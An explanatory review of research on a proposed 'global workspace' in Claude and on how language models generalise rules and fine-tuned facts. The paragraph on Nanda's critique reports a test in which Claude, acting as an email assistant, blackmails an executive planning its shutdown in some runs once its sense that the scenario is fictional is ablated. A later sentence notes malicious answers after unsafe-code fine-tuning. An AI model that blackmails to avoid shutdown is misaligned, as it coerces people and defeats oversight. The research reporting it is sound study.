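Claude could also bring some concepts into the J-space when told to. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly, and the lens showed "orange" partway through the word "crookedly". When it was told to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". A concept appeared less often when Claude was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned.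 Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Merely mentioning a concept could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as telling Claude to focus on it. The arithmetic is therefore better evidence of control than the fruit, because the prompt mentioned neither nine nor seven.

To test reasoning, the researchers used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps made the matching answer the most likely one 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers directly. If the animal swap had worked because the direction for "spider" already contained some of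 the direction for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

The fourth property had weaker support. A single swap of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words, which the lens had barely detected. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may miss the directions Claude uses for them.

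The last property, selectivity, implies that some swaps should have no effect. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations at the question. When asked to name the language, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The results were similar for all eight passages. The swap left the passage's own activations unaltered, so Claude may still have used the J-space there. The experiment shows only that Claude can continue the passage without the "Spanish" label at the question.

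An experiment on line lengths avoids this problem. Claude can continue a text with line breaks in about the right place, which requires it to track line length. No numbers appeared in the lens while it wrote these continuations. When asked how many characters a line had, Claude answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65. When Claude had to give only the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S". Claude apparently had the information in every case but put it into the J-space only when the question required it.

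### What Claude could do without the J-space

The researchers then removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a range of layers. They left in place the directions for words Claude was already likely to output next, so that the ablation would interfere with its reasoning rather than its output. The results on fourteen tasks fell into two groups.

| Little affected, even by the heaviest ablation | Worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
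|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Questions with an unstated middle step |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summaries |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Translation |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets |

Accuracy on the questions with a middle step fell almost to zero. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude needs the J-space for flexible thinking but not for automatic processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't depend on the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the trivia results.

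The table also fits a simpler explanation. In every task on the left, Claude chooses from a few options or finds the answer in the text, while in every task on the right it has to produce its own words. We might expect removing word-like directions to hurt the tasks on the right more. School mathematics problems are a fairer comparison, because Claude has to produce the answer whether it writes out its working or answers directly. The ablation did much less damage when Claude wrote out its working, as we would expect if the J-space normally holds the intermediate steps.

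After a milder ablation, Claude still narrated its stream of consciousness fluently when asked, but in a flatter, more mechanical style. The same thing happened when it described the feelings of an imagined person opening an unexpected letter. The J-space therefore seems to help Claude write about experience in general, and the change is not evidence that Claude has experiences of its own.

### Two of the theory's architects respond

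In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), an outside commentary invited by Anthropic, Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark in consciousness research. They accept that the J-space makes information globally available, which is one of their two criteria for a conscious machine. They see only preliminary signs of the other, self-monitoring. For example, when Claude failed to keep a forbidden concept out of the J-space, the word "damn" appeared there in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent in the base model. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the instruction itself, rather than the failure, may have caused the word to appear.

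Dehaene and Naccache at first found two important features missing, one of which was a tight limit on capacity. About 25 lens directions are active at a time, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Gurnee and colleagues responded by giving Claude lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of those read so far, and one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 appeared after Claude had read only the first few. The 25 directions may therefore represent a few ideas, each spread over many words.

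The other missing feature was ignition. In a new experiment, the researchers replaced the name of a country with a blend of the input vectors for two countries, in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend. From about the start of the proposed workspace, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the lens. But it covers the whole activation, most of which lies outside the J-space, so the switch is not unique to the workspace. The J-space differed only in settling on one country somewhat sooner.

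Feedback loops sustain the contents of the brain's workspace, while information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction. Dehaene and Naccache think that the sequence of layers, and the text a model writes and then reads, might partly make up for the lack of feedback loops. They also point out that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so any sense of self it had would be very unlike a person's.

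They proposed running tests on Claude that psychologists already use on people and animals:

- **The local-global test.** After hearing AAAAB many times, a listener can expect the B even though it breaks the run of As. In people, noticing the break doesn't require consciousness, but learning the whole pattern does.
- **Trace conditioning.** Learning to link two events across a gap seems to require conscious access, while linking overlapping events doesn't. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river", with other words between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space harmed predictions across longer gaps but not when the words were adjacent.
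- **Inclusion and exclusion.** Claude reads about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and has to name either the country or a different one. Removing the implied country's direction from the early workspace layers hardly affected naming it, but made Claude fail to avoid it about five times as often.
- **Error monitoring.** Researchers could check whether the J-space carries Claude's confidence and its sense of what it doesn't know.

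Apparently no one has run the local-global test yet. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged drafts with Lindsey, and several of the study's experiments came from that exchange.

### Is the lens bound to find words?

The lens always outputs a list of words because it was built from effects on words, so it would have produced such lists even if Claude did most of its reasoning in some other form. The researchers therefore also measured concepts without the lens, by averaging Claude's activations over prompts about each concept. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part.

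| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers | Answer matches the new middle step |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance in the first experiment and about 10 to 15 per cent in the second, yet it had most of the effect. The first column is still somewhat circular, because the lens picks out whatever tends to make Claude say "rugby", so that part should be better at producing that word. The second column is stronger evidence because the right answer is a different word from the one swapped in, so making Claude more likely to say "ant", for example, doesn't explain why it answers "6".

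A similar worry applies to broadcasting. Claude's feed-forward networks amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign of a broadcasting hub. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, reply in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that a method based on effects on the output would be expected to find influential directions, even if they had nothing else in common. They distinguish three claims:

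1. Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
2. These representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
3. The stream also connects specialised modules, as the theory says.

Butlin and colleagues think the study strongly supports the first claim. They are unsure of the second, partly because nobody knows how information gets into the J-space, and they note that the study offers no evidence of modules. Gurnee and colleagues did find a small set of attention heads that pass lens directions from token to token. Switching these heads off reduced reports of implanted thoughts from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads did not reduce them. Butlin and colleagues consider this suggestive but inconclusive, because the heads might carry only some of the J-space.

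Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, raises a related problem with experiments in which Claude writes at length. In one test, Claude acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which it described the situation as a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Nanda points out that removing the directions might simply have stopped Claude from writing those words, which would have affected what it wrote next.

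The vocabulary also limits what the lens can find. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it splits "prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, into two unrelated words. The lens doesn't show how concepts relate to each other either, so a list containing "cats", "dogs" and "chase" wouldn't show who is chasing whom. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude's workspace may be verbal because Claude can act only by producing words. If so, a model that also produces images might develop a partly visual workspace, which researchers could test.

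### Open models and better lenses

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried them on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 texts instead of 1,000 to make the lens. Nanda says they replicated the core claims, but the detailed results were mixed. Tests on several languages and on misspelt words worked, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. On questions with a middle step, however, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The experiments on arithmetic and on planning rhymes failed. Nanda thinks this may be because the replication had mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. The evidence that the J-space holds steps of reasoning therefore still comes mainly from Claude.

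Qwen's vocabulary has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and the lens unexpectedly showed these after ambiguous sentences. When the researchers steered the model away from these tokens, it missed puns more often.

The Jacobian lens is meant to improve on the logit lens, an older method that applies the output matrix directly to earlier layers, as if they used the final layer's format. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, so the method may not suit small or old models. It has had more success with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that takes images as well as text. *Reading into VLM hallucinations using the Jacobian lens* reports using the lens to read and edit what the model had detected in a picture.

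*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* introduces a version of the lens that calculates the Jacobians differently, so that fewer errors build up on the way back through the layers. It gives clearer readouts in early layers and detects some concepts that the original misses. This matters for the theory because Gurnee and colleagues did not know whether the first third of Claude's layers lacked workspace content or their lens failed to detect it.

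In October 2026, Anthropic published preliminary results for another version, the J++ lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and learns a weight for each cluster. The weighting mostly serves to discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens revealed intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

### What the theory added

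Global workspace theory gave the researchers a reason to test the same representations for five properties, even though some of these, such as reporting a word and reasoning with it, might have been unrelated. The theory also predicted what should not change, such as Claude's ability to continue a Spanish passage, and the researchers could adapt experiments from decades of work on it.

Some of the findings were predictable without the theory. Nanda argues that any network that solves a problem in several steps has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and that a shared format is efficient if many parts of the network write and read those results. Before reading the study, he already suspected that models had such a store. He is convinced that Claude does, but has no strong view on whether it resembles a global workspace. His argument accounts for the reasoning and flexible-use results.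 The evidence is weaker for the predictions more distinctive to the theory, which concern limited capacity, competition and ignition.

The comparison can also become too easy to defend. If a transformer lacks feedback loops or separate modules, a supporter can say that these are only how the brain implements a workspace, in Marr's sense of implementation. That may be right, but if researchers decide it after seeing the results, almost any model could pass. They would do better to state beforehand which features a workspace must have.

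Finding no J-space in Claude would not have refuted the theory as an account of people either, because human brains might still have a workspace. The study bears more directly on Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion that a workspace is a universal solution for flexible thinking, which brains and artificial networks both arrive at. Testing that suggestion would require studying many models and looking for any that reason well without a workspace.

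Applying the theory to experience is riskier still. Scientists developed it by comparing conscious and unconscious processing in people, so it may leave out conditions that consciousness requires but that are present in both cases, such as a living body. Butlin and colleagues therefore remain highly uncertain whether Claude has experiences, even if it has a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache, however, think that once scientists can explain how the brain processes conscious information, there will be nothing further to explain.

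## When do models learn a rule rather than memorise cases?

Dehaene and Naccache suggested that a workspace makes flexible thinking possible, which includes dealing with unfamiliar cases. A language model can do that reliably only if it has learned something more general than its training examples. If a model answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57, it may have seen that sum in its training text, or it may have learned to add. To tell which, researchers test models on cases the models can't have seen.

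### What makes a case new?

For decades, researchers tested generalisation by shuffling a dataset, training a model on most of it and testing the model on the rest. The test examples were new but of the same sort as the training examples. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) point out that models can score very well on such tests and still fail when new examples differ systematically from the training examples. They reviewed 449 papers and distinguished six types of generalisation.

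| Type | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | The combination of familiar parts, which the model has to interpret | Following a command that combines known words in a new way |
| Structural | The grammatical form, which the model has to process or produce | Inflecting an invented word |
| Task | The task itself | Answering questions after training only to predict text |
| Language | The language | Learning a task from English examples and doing it in Japanese |
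| Domain | The topic, style or period | Translating internet posts after training on formal text |
| Robustness | An accidental pattern in the training data no longer holds | Recognising that "I am a gay man" isn't abusive, although "gay" often occurs in abusive comments |

Generalising to longer inputs fits best under compositional generalisation, because a 20-digit sum has the same parts as a 10-digit one and requires the same procedure. Hupkes and colleagues mention length as a known difficulty but don't include it among the six types.

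Researchers can't tell whether a case is new to a model unless they know its training data. Companies seldom publish this data for large models, so many of the clearest experiments use small models that researchers train from scratch.

### Plus or quus?

Even a careful choice of new cases leaves a problem that Saul Kripke described in 1982, in a book about Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they also fit a function that Kripke called "quus":

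$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the person now answers 125 to 68 + 57, that rules out this function but not a version that first differs from addition when the numbers reach a million. Kripke asked what fact about the person could make it true that they had meant "plus" all along.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the argument to language models. A model's training text and any test set are both finite records of past use, so a perfect score can't establish that the model has learned the rule. A model, like a person, may have a disposition to answer in a certain way, but the sceptic can ask how we know that it is a disposition to add rather than to "quadd". Kripke's own answer was that a community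 keeps correcting its members, but Barman and colleagues reply that a test only checks a model against a fixed list of answers.

The argument applies equally to people, so it can't show that models in particular fail to follow rules. It does mean researchers need more than a score to decide which rule a model has learned. They can assume the model has learned the simplest rule that fits, or look at how it gets its answers.

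### Writing a formula and following a procedure

Barman and colleagues propose testing two abilities that should help a learner go beyond its examples. One is abstraction, which here means replacing particular quantities with variables and applying the resulting formula to new quantities. The other is recursion, which means applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output.

Researchers tested abstraction with 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. In one pair, the first problem says that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write her income as $(a-b-c)d$, then use its own formula to calculate the income of a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is $3,485. Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B were almost equally accurate when they solved such problems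 directly, at 91.6 and 90.2 per cent. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent, a large difference that the direct test had not shown.

With quantities of up to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5 per cent, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent. These drops are weaker evidence about abstraction, because Qwen3-32B's main difficulty was probably the arithmetic. It scored only 45.3 per cent when it solved the problems directly with the same large quantities already matched to variables.

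To test recursion, the researchers gave models a step-by-step procedure for adding two numbers and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of 5-digit sums right and 39 per cent of 35-digit sums. We should expect some decline, because longer sums have more steps to get wrong. If the model were equally accurate on each digit at every length, its score on sums with seven times as many digits would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, so it did only somewhat worse than expected. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 per cent to zero, compared with the 25 per cent that the same calculation gives.

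Qwen3-32B's written steps show that it wasn't following the procedure in the prompt, even when its answers were correct. Given 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded a 0 for every digit of the answer. The last line of its working would have produced 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched its working, and it got the carried digit right about half the time, no better than guessing. The model could evidently add by some other method.

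These results cover ten open models with 135 million to 70 billion weights. The researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode and gave no model a calculator, so the results don't show how well current reasoning models would do.

Models can also fail much more abruptly. Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits, got 94.4 per cent of such sums right, but only 0.1 per cent when the numbers had one or two more digits. Occasional slips can't explain a drop that large. Part of the problem may be lining up the digits. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on up to 20 digits, got no sums right at 21 or 22 digits, but it got 72.9 per cent right when researchers also supplied each digit's column position. The positions contain no instructions for carrying, so the model must have learned more about addition than its score of zero reflected.

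### Hedgehogs and pizzas

Small artificial datasets let researchers control exactly which combinations are new. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a dataset of commands that a network must translate into actions. "Look opposite left twice" becomes turn left, turn left, look, turn left, turn left, look. In one test, the training set includes "jump" only by itself, and the network must then translate longer commands that contain it. Networks that had mastered the training commands failed badly on new combinations.

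In COGS, a benchmark that Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, models translate English sentences into logical notation that represents their meaning. "Hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and then as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), transformers scored 96 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of sentence and 16 to 35 per cent on new kinds.

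Most of the COGS tests put a word in a new position, and the harder ones put a whole type of phrase in a new position. In training, noun phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects. The test includes sentences like "The pizza in the oven burned", where such a phrase is the subject. Some researchers consider this unfair, because the training data also fit a rule that allows these phrases only after the verb. Like someone who learned quus, a network that learned this rule would be right on every example it had seen but wrong on some new ones.

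In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) think the test is reasonable but the training data are too uniform. They counted the different ways a dataset builds each type of phrase. For example, "a cat" and "the mice" are built the same way, but "a cat on a mat" is built differently. They then varied this number in COGS and in over a hundred versions of SCAN. Models generalised better when the variety was greater, and it helped with new arrangements of phrases as much as with new positions for words. This suggests transformers have no special difficulty with structure.

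*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that later systems have reached nearly perfect scores on SCAN and COGS, though usually with extra training data or special architectures. SLOG, a harder successor, tests 17 kinds of new structure. In 2023, the language models T5 and LLaMA scored about 40 per cent on it, against 70.8 per cent for a parser with hand-written rules for combining meanings. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) reports a score of 67.3 per cent for a small network that learns such rules from the data.

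Wei also found that an average score can be misleading. The network scored 41.4 per cent on questions containing modified noun phrases, but it got every question right in six of the ten subtypes and every question wrong in the other four. It could handle "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", where the object follows the verb as usual, but not "What did a mouse award to a girl?", where the object has moved to the front. The network sorts words into a small set of discrete codes, which may make such all-or-nothing results more likely than in an ordinary language model.

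These benchmarks provide little evidence about today's large models. Moisio and colleagues report that pretrained models easily handle sentences like the one about the pizza, but the training data for such models already contains many similar sentences. DISCOVER's tests of new combinations had the same limitation.

### Which verb moves to the front?

English questions are a well-known case in which two rules fit most of the evidence. To turn "My walrus can giggle" into a question, we move "can" to the front. A learner might conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves (a linear rule) or that the main clause's auxiliary moves (a hierarchical rule, because it depends on the sentence's structure). The two rules give different results for "My walrus that will eat can giggle." The hierarchical rule correctly gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", while the linear rule gives "Will my walrus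 that eat can giggle?" Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few such sentences to learn the right rule without an inborn constraint.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained 1,200 recurrent networks on questions that fit both rules. They also trained the networks to copy statements, including ones like the second walrus sentence, so that such sentences would not be completely new. The results were mixed, although Futrell and Mahowald summarise them as showing a linear heuristic. One of the six architectures, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with attention, usually moved the correct verb. Three others mostly moved the first auxiliary, and the two simplest showed little preference. The researchers scored only the first word of each question, because even the best architecture got 13 per cent of whole questions right.

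Several architectures moved the wrong auxiliary even though probes could identify the main auxiliary from their internal states. These networks had the information needed for the hierarchical rule but had not learned to apply it.

In 2021, *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported a strong preference for the linear rule in transformers too. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, showed that the training objective was part of the reason. Earlier experiments had trained networks to produce the question from the statement. A language model learns to predict the statement as well. For a statement and question that together make 21 tokens, training minimises their total surprisal:

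$$S(t_1) + S(t_2) + \dots + S(t_{21})$$

where $t_n$ is the $n$th token. The older objective includes only the terms for the question, which here are those from $t_{12}$ onwards.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on up to five tasks. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on familiar kinds of sentence, but only those trained on language modelling consistently learned the hierarchical rule. These models averaged about 75 per cent on English questions, and some runs reached 100 per cent. A recurrent network without attention also learned this rule when trained as a language model.

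They suggest that a hierarchical grammar is the simplest way to predict whole sentences, even if the linear rule is simpler for questions alone. To test this, they wrote several grammars for the related task of choosing the right verb form. They scored each grammar by adding the logarithms of two probabilities, one that is higher for simpler grammars and one that is higher for grammars that fit the data better. The best grammar has the total closest to zero.

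| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −1,235 | −220 |
| A list of memorised sentence types | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any kind of word can follow any other | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types of sentence, the hierarchical grammar is clearly best, and transformers trained on those sentences generalised hierarchically. With 12 types, a grammar with almost no structure is best, and the transformers showed no preference between the two rules. Two datasets can't establish a general law, but they suggest that variety matters partly because a longer list of sentence types is harder to memorise.

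Whether a model learns the hierarchical rule depends on the training data as well as the training objective. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (*Sometimes I am a Tree*, 2024) trained language models from 50 random starting points and varied the statements they were trained to copy. Most models learned the rule when every statement had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My walrus that will eat can giggle", but none did when no statement had one. When the training data contained few distinct sentence structures, models tended to memorise individual patterns instead of learning either rule.

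With mixed data, some models kept switching between the rules during training. The others settled on one rule and scored either 100 per cent or zero on the critical questions, depending on their random starting point. All the models handled familiar sentences perfectly, so an ordinary test could not have distinguished them.

### "A beautiful five days"

Controlled training experiments can also use ordinary English if researchers edit the training text. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They found only 2,448 examples in the 11.5 million utterances of BabyLM. This collection of about 100 million words is closer to a person's experience of language than a large model's training text is.

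The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on different versions of the BabyLM corpus. A model passed a test item if it scored a phrase like "a beautiful five days" higher than all four altered versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The scores allowed for how common the individual words were. Random guessing would pass 6.25 per cent of items.

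Models trained on the full text passed about 70 per cent of the items. After Misra and Mahowald removed every example they had found, new models still passed 47 per cent. A simpler model that only counts sequences of up to four words passed none. Misra and Mahowald also trained models on text in which they had replaced the examples with a scrambled order, as in "five beautiful a days". These models passed 37 per cent of the tests for the scrambled order and about 43 per cent of those for the real one, even though they had seen only the scrambled order, so something else in English must have supported the real construction.

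To find out what, they also removed related phrases. Without phrases like "a few days" and sentences that treat a plural amount as singular, such as "Five miles is a long way to go", the unseen construction became 36.5 per cent less likely on average. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look more like the construction. The models also depended on a cruder pattern. In BabyLM, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, and evening this out also lowered the scores, even for the model that counts word sequences. Removing an equally large random part of the text had less effect, so the loss of data doesn't explain these results.

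The search may have missed some examples. To test how much this could matter, Misra and Mahowald left most of the examples in place and replaced 300 with scrambled versions. The results barely changed, so a few hundred missed examples probably weren't enough to teach the models the construction.

Among models that saw the construction, those that saw it with many different adjectives and nouns learned it better than those that saw the same few words repeatedly. This fits the findings of Moisio and colleagues and of Qin and colleagues, although each study measured a different kind of variety.

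The study covers one English construction, and mainly its form. The models trained without examples of it disfavoured phrases like "a blue five pencils", as people do, but the researchers didn't test whether the models could interpret "a beautiful five days" as a single stretch of time.

### Clock arithmetic and delayed generalisation

Ahuja and colleagues' language models mastered familiar sentences long before they generalised hierarchically. Researchers call this kind of delay "grokking". Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in networks that fitted their training examples perfectly but only much later began to get unseen ones right.

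The best-understood example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did this with 113 numbers instead of 12, after training on some of the possible sums. For numbers $a$ and $b$, the network's method has three steps:

1. Place each number on several circles. On each circle, $a$ has the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that differs between circles.
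2. Combine the coordinates to get the position of the sum, using identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, and add up the scores from all the circles. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

A network that used only one circle would be prone to mistakes. If $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side of it score 0.998. If $k = 40$, those neighbours score −0.61. Adding the scores from several circles makes the right answer stand out.

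Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised its training sums. It then built the circular method gradually, while its accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. Training penalised large weights, which helped remove the memorised answers, and accuracy rose sharply once they were gone. The network therefore learned the rule much more gradually than its test scores improved.

### Broad categories before narrow ones

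Learning can also move from broad patterns to narrow ones. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained 100 tiny transformers on an artificial language and saved them at many stages of training. Sentences in this language contain one word from each of four 40-word categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. The P word determines which quarter of the Q words can follow.

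On average, the models first learned that a Q word comes next, then which half of the Q words it belongs to, and finally which quarter. Partway through training, one model ranked all 40 Q words above every other word but mixed the permitted and forbidden ones together. It was overgeneralising, since it gave high probabilities to sentences that never occurred in its training data. Wang and colleagues conclude that transformers start from the most abstract patterns and narrow them down, whereas some psychologists think children build up from specific phrases.

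A simpler explanation is that the models first learned whatever most improved their predictions. The language has 170 words, so a uniform guess at the last word of the pattern has a surprisal of about 7.4 bits. Narrowing the guess to Q words lowers this by 2.1 bits, to 5.3, while each finer distinction lowers it by only 1 more. The models also represented each word with only four numbers, which left little room for fine distinctions early on.

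"Abstract" here describes a broad category, not a rule that depends on sentence structure. In the original word order, the word just before the Q word is enough to predict which Q words can follow. The result therefore fits Qin and colleagues' account that models rely on nearby words before they learn hierarchical rules. Wang and colleagues also say they are certain that large models can't learn to assemble word pieces before they learn grammar. That claim goes well beyond the evidence from such small models, especially since every permitted sentence in their language was equally common.

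### What a mechanism adds to a score

A model can contain a rule that doesn't show in its behaviour. After 15,000 training steps, one of Ahuja and colleagues' models got 30 per cent of the critical questions right. When the researchers switched off some of its attention heads, the smaller network that remained got all of them right. Switching off a different set left a network that got them all wrong, as the linear rule would. The researchers could find both networks for most of training, even as the whole model moved towards the hierarchical rule. When they added training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a network that followed the linear one.

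The researchers used 100 of the critical questions to choose which heads to keep, so the selection itself might have created the rule. But the same procedure failed on networks with random weights. It also failed on models with only one attention head per layer. These models still generalised fairly well, so the two competing networks can't be the whole explanation.

A successful probe is weaker evidence that a model has learned a rule than an identified mechanism is. Barman and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.2-1B to represent numbers more explicitly. A probe could then read the last digit of a sum from its activations 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent for the ordinary fine-tuned version. Yet the model trained this way got only 0.1 per cent of sums right when they had three or four more digits than those in training.

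Knowing how a model works can explain why it succeeds and where it will fail. The circular method works for all 12,769 pairs of numbers in the modular task, including those missing from the training set. It can't do ordinary addition, because numbers that differ by 113 have the same position on every circle. Large language models may not have a single general algorithm for arithmetic. Barman and colleagues cite work by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who found that these models use many partial heuristics instead. The heuristics cover more than memorised sums, but they don't form a rule that works for all numbers.

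Kripke would not have accepted a circuit as a complete answer. He pointed out that a calculator is finite and can break down, so its parts don't settle which function it is meant to compute. But a circuit can help researchers tell whether a network computes plus or quus. A network that computes quus has to treat numbers differently once they reach 57, and researchers can look for the part of the circuit that does this even if they have tested the network only on smaller numbers.

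## How far does fine-tuning carry beyond its examples?

Developers fine-tune a model on a few thousand examples to teach it something more general, such as a body of facts or a way of treating customers. Everyone agrees on how the rule for addition applies to new cases, but it is harder to know in advance how far a model will extend examples of facts or conduct, partly because it combines them with what it learned in pretraining. Some fine-tuned models have failed to draw a simple conclusion from a fact they were taught. Others, after learning to write unsafe code, have given malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

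### Facts that work in only one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on a statement like "B's mother is A" couldn't answer "Who is A's son?" They called this the reversal curse. One of their datasets describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". After training on sentences that start with her name, a model could describe her but couldn't name the film's director.

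The training objective may explain this. Fine-tuning on such a sentence makes the description more probable after the name, but it doesn't directly make the name more probable after the description. A model trained on next-token prediction therefore has to learn the two directions separately, even though people would call them one fact.

Models can usually reverse a fact if it is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its prompt, then asked the same questions in both cases.

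The first test used the celebrities, who come in two groups. The training sentences always put the name before the description for one group, but use both orders for the other. The test presented descriptions from the first group and checked whether the model assigned the right name a higher probability than three wrong ones. The model was almost always right when the documents were in its prompt, but without them it did about as well as chance, or 25%.

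After fine-tuning, the model was almost never right. It always preferred names that had come after a description in training, and those names belonged to the second group. So the model had learned something from the order of the sentences that led it to the wrong answers on this test.

To make sure that pretraining couldn't help, Lampinen and colleagues also used invented words. For example, a model that had learned "femp are more dangerous than glon" had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Learning from the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin, perhaps because long prompts full of nonsense words are hard to use. Another dataset had 69 logical arguments, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning gave better results than guessing, and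 learning from the prompt gave much better ones.

The reversal curse isn't absolute. In Lampinen and colleagues' largest dataset, a fine-tuned model could reverse some of the facts. The dataset has 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real nouns, verbs and adjectives. The researchers suggest that related facts helped. A model that has learned both that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings may have a second way to connect eagles to birds. Neither fine-tuning nor in-context learning worked well when the documents gave only the larger category that a category belonged to and the model had to infer the rest.

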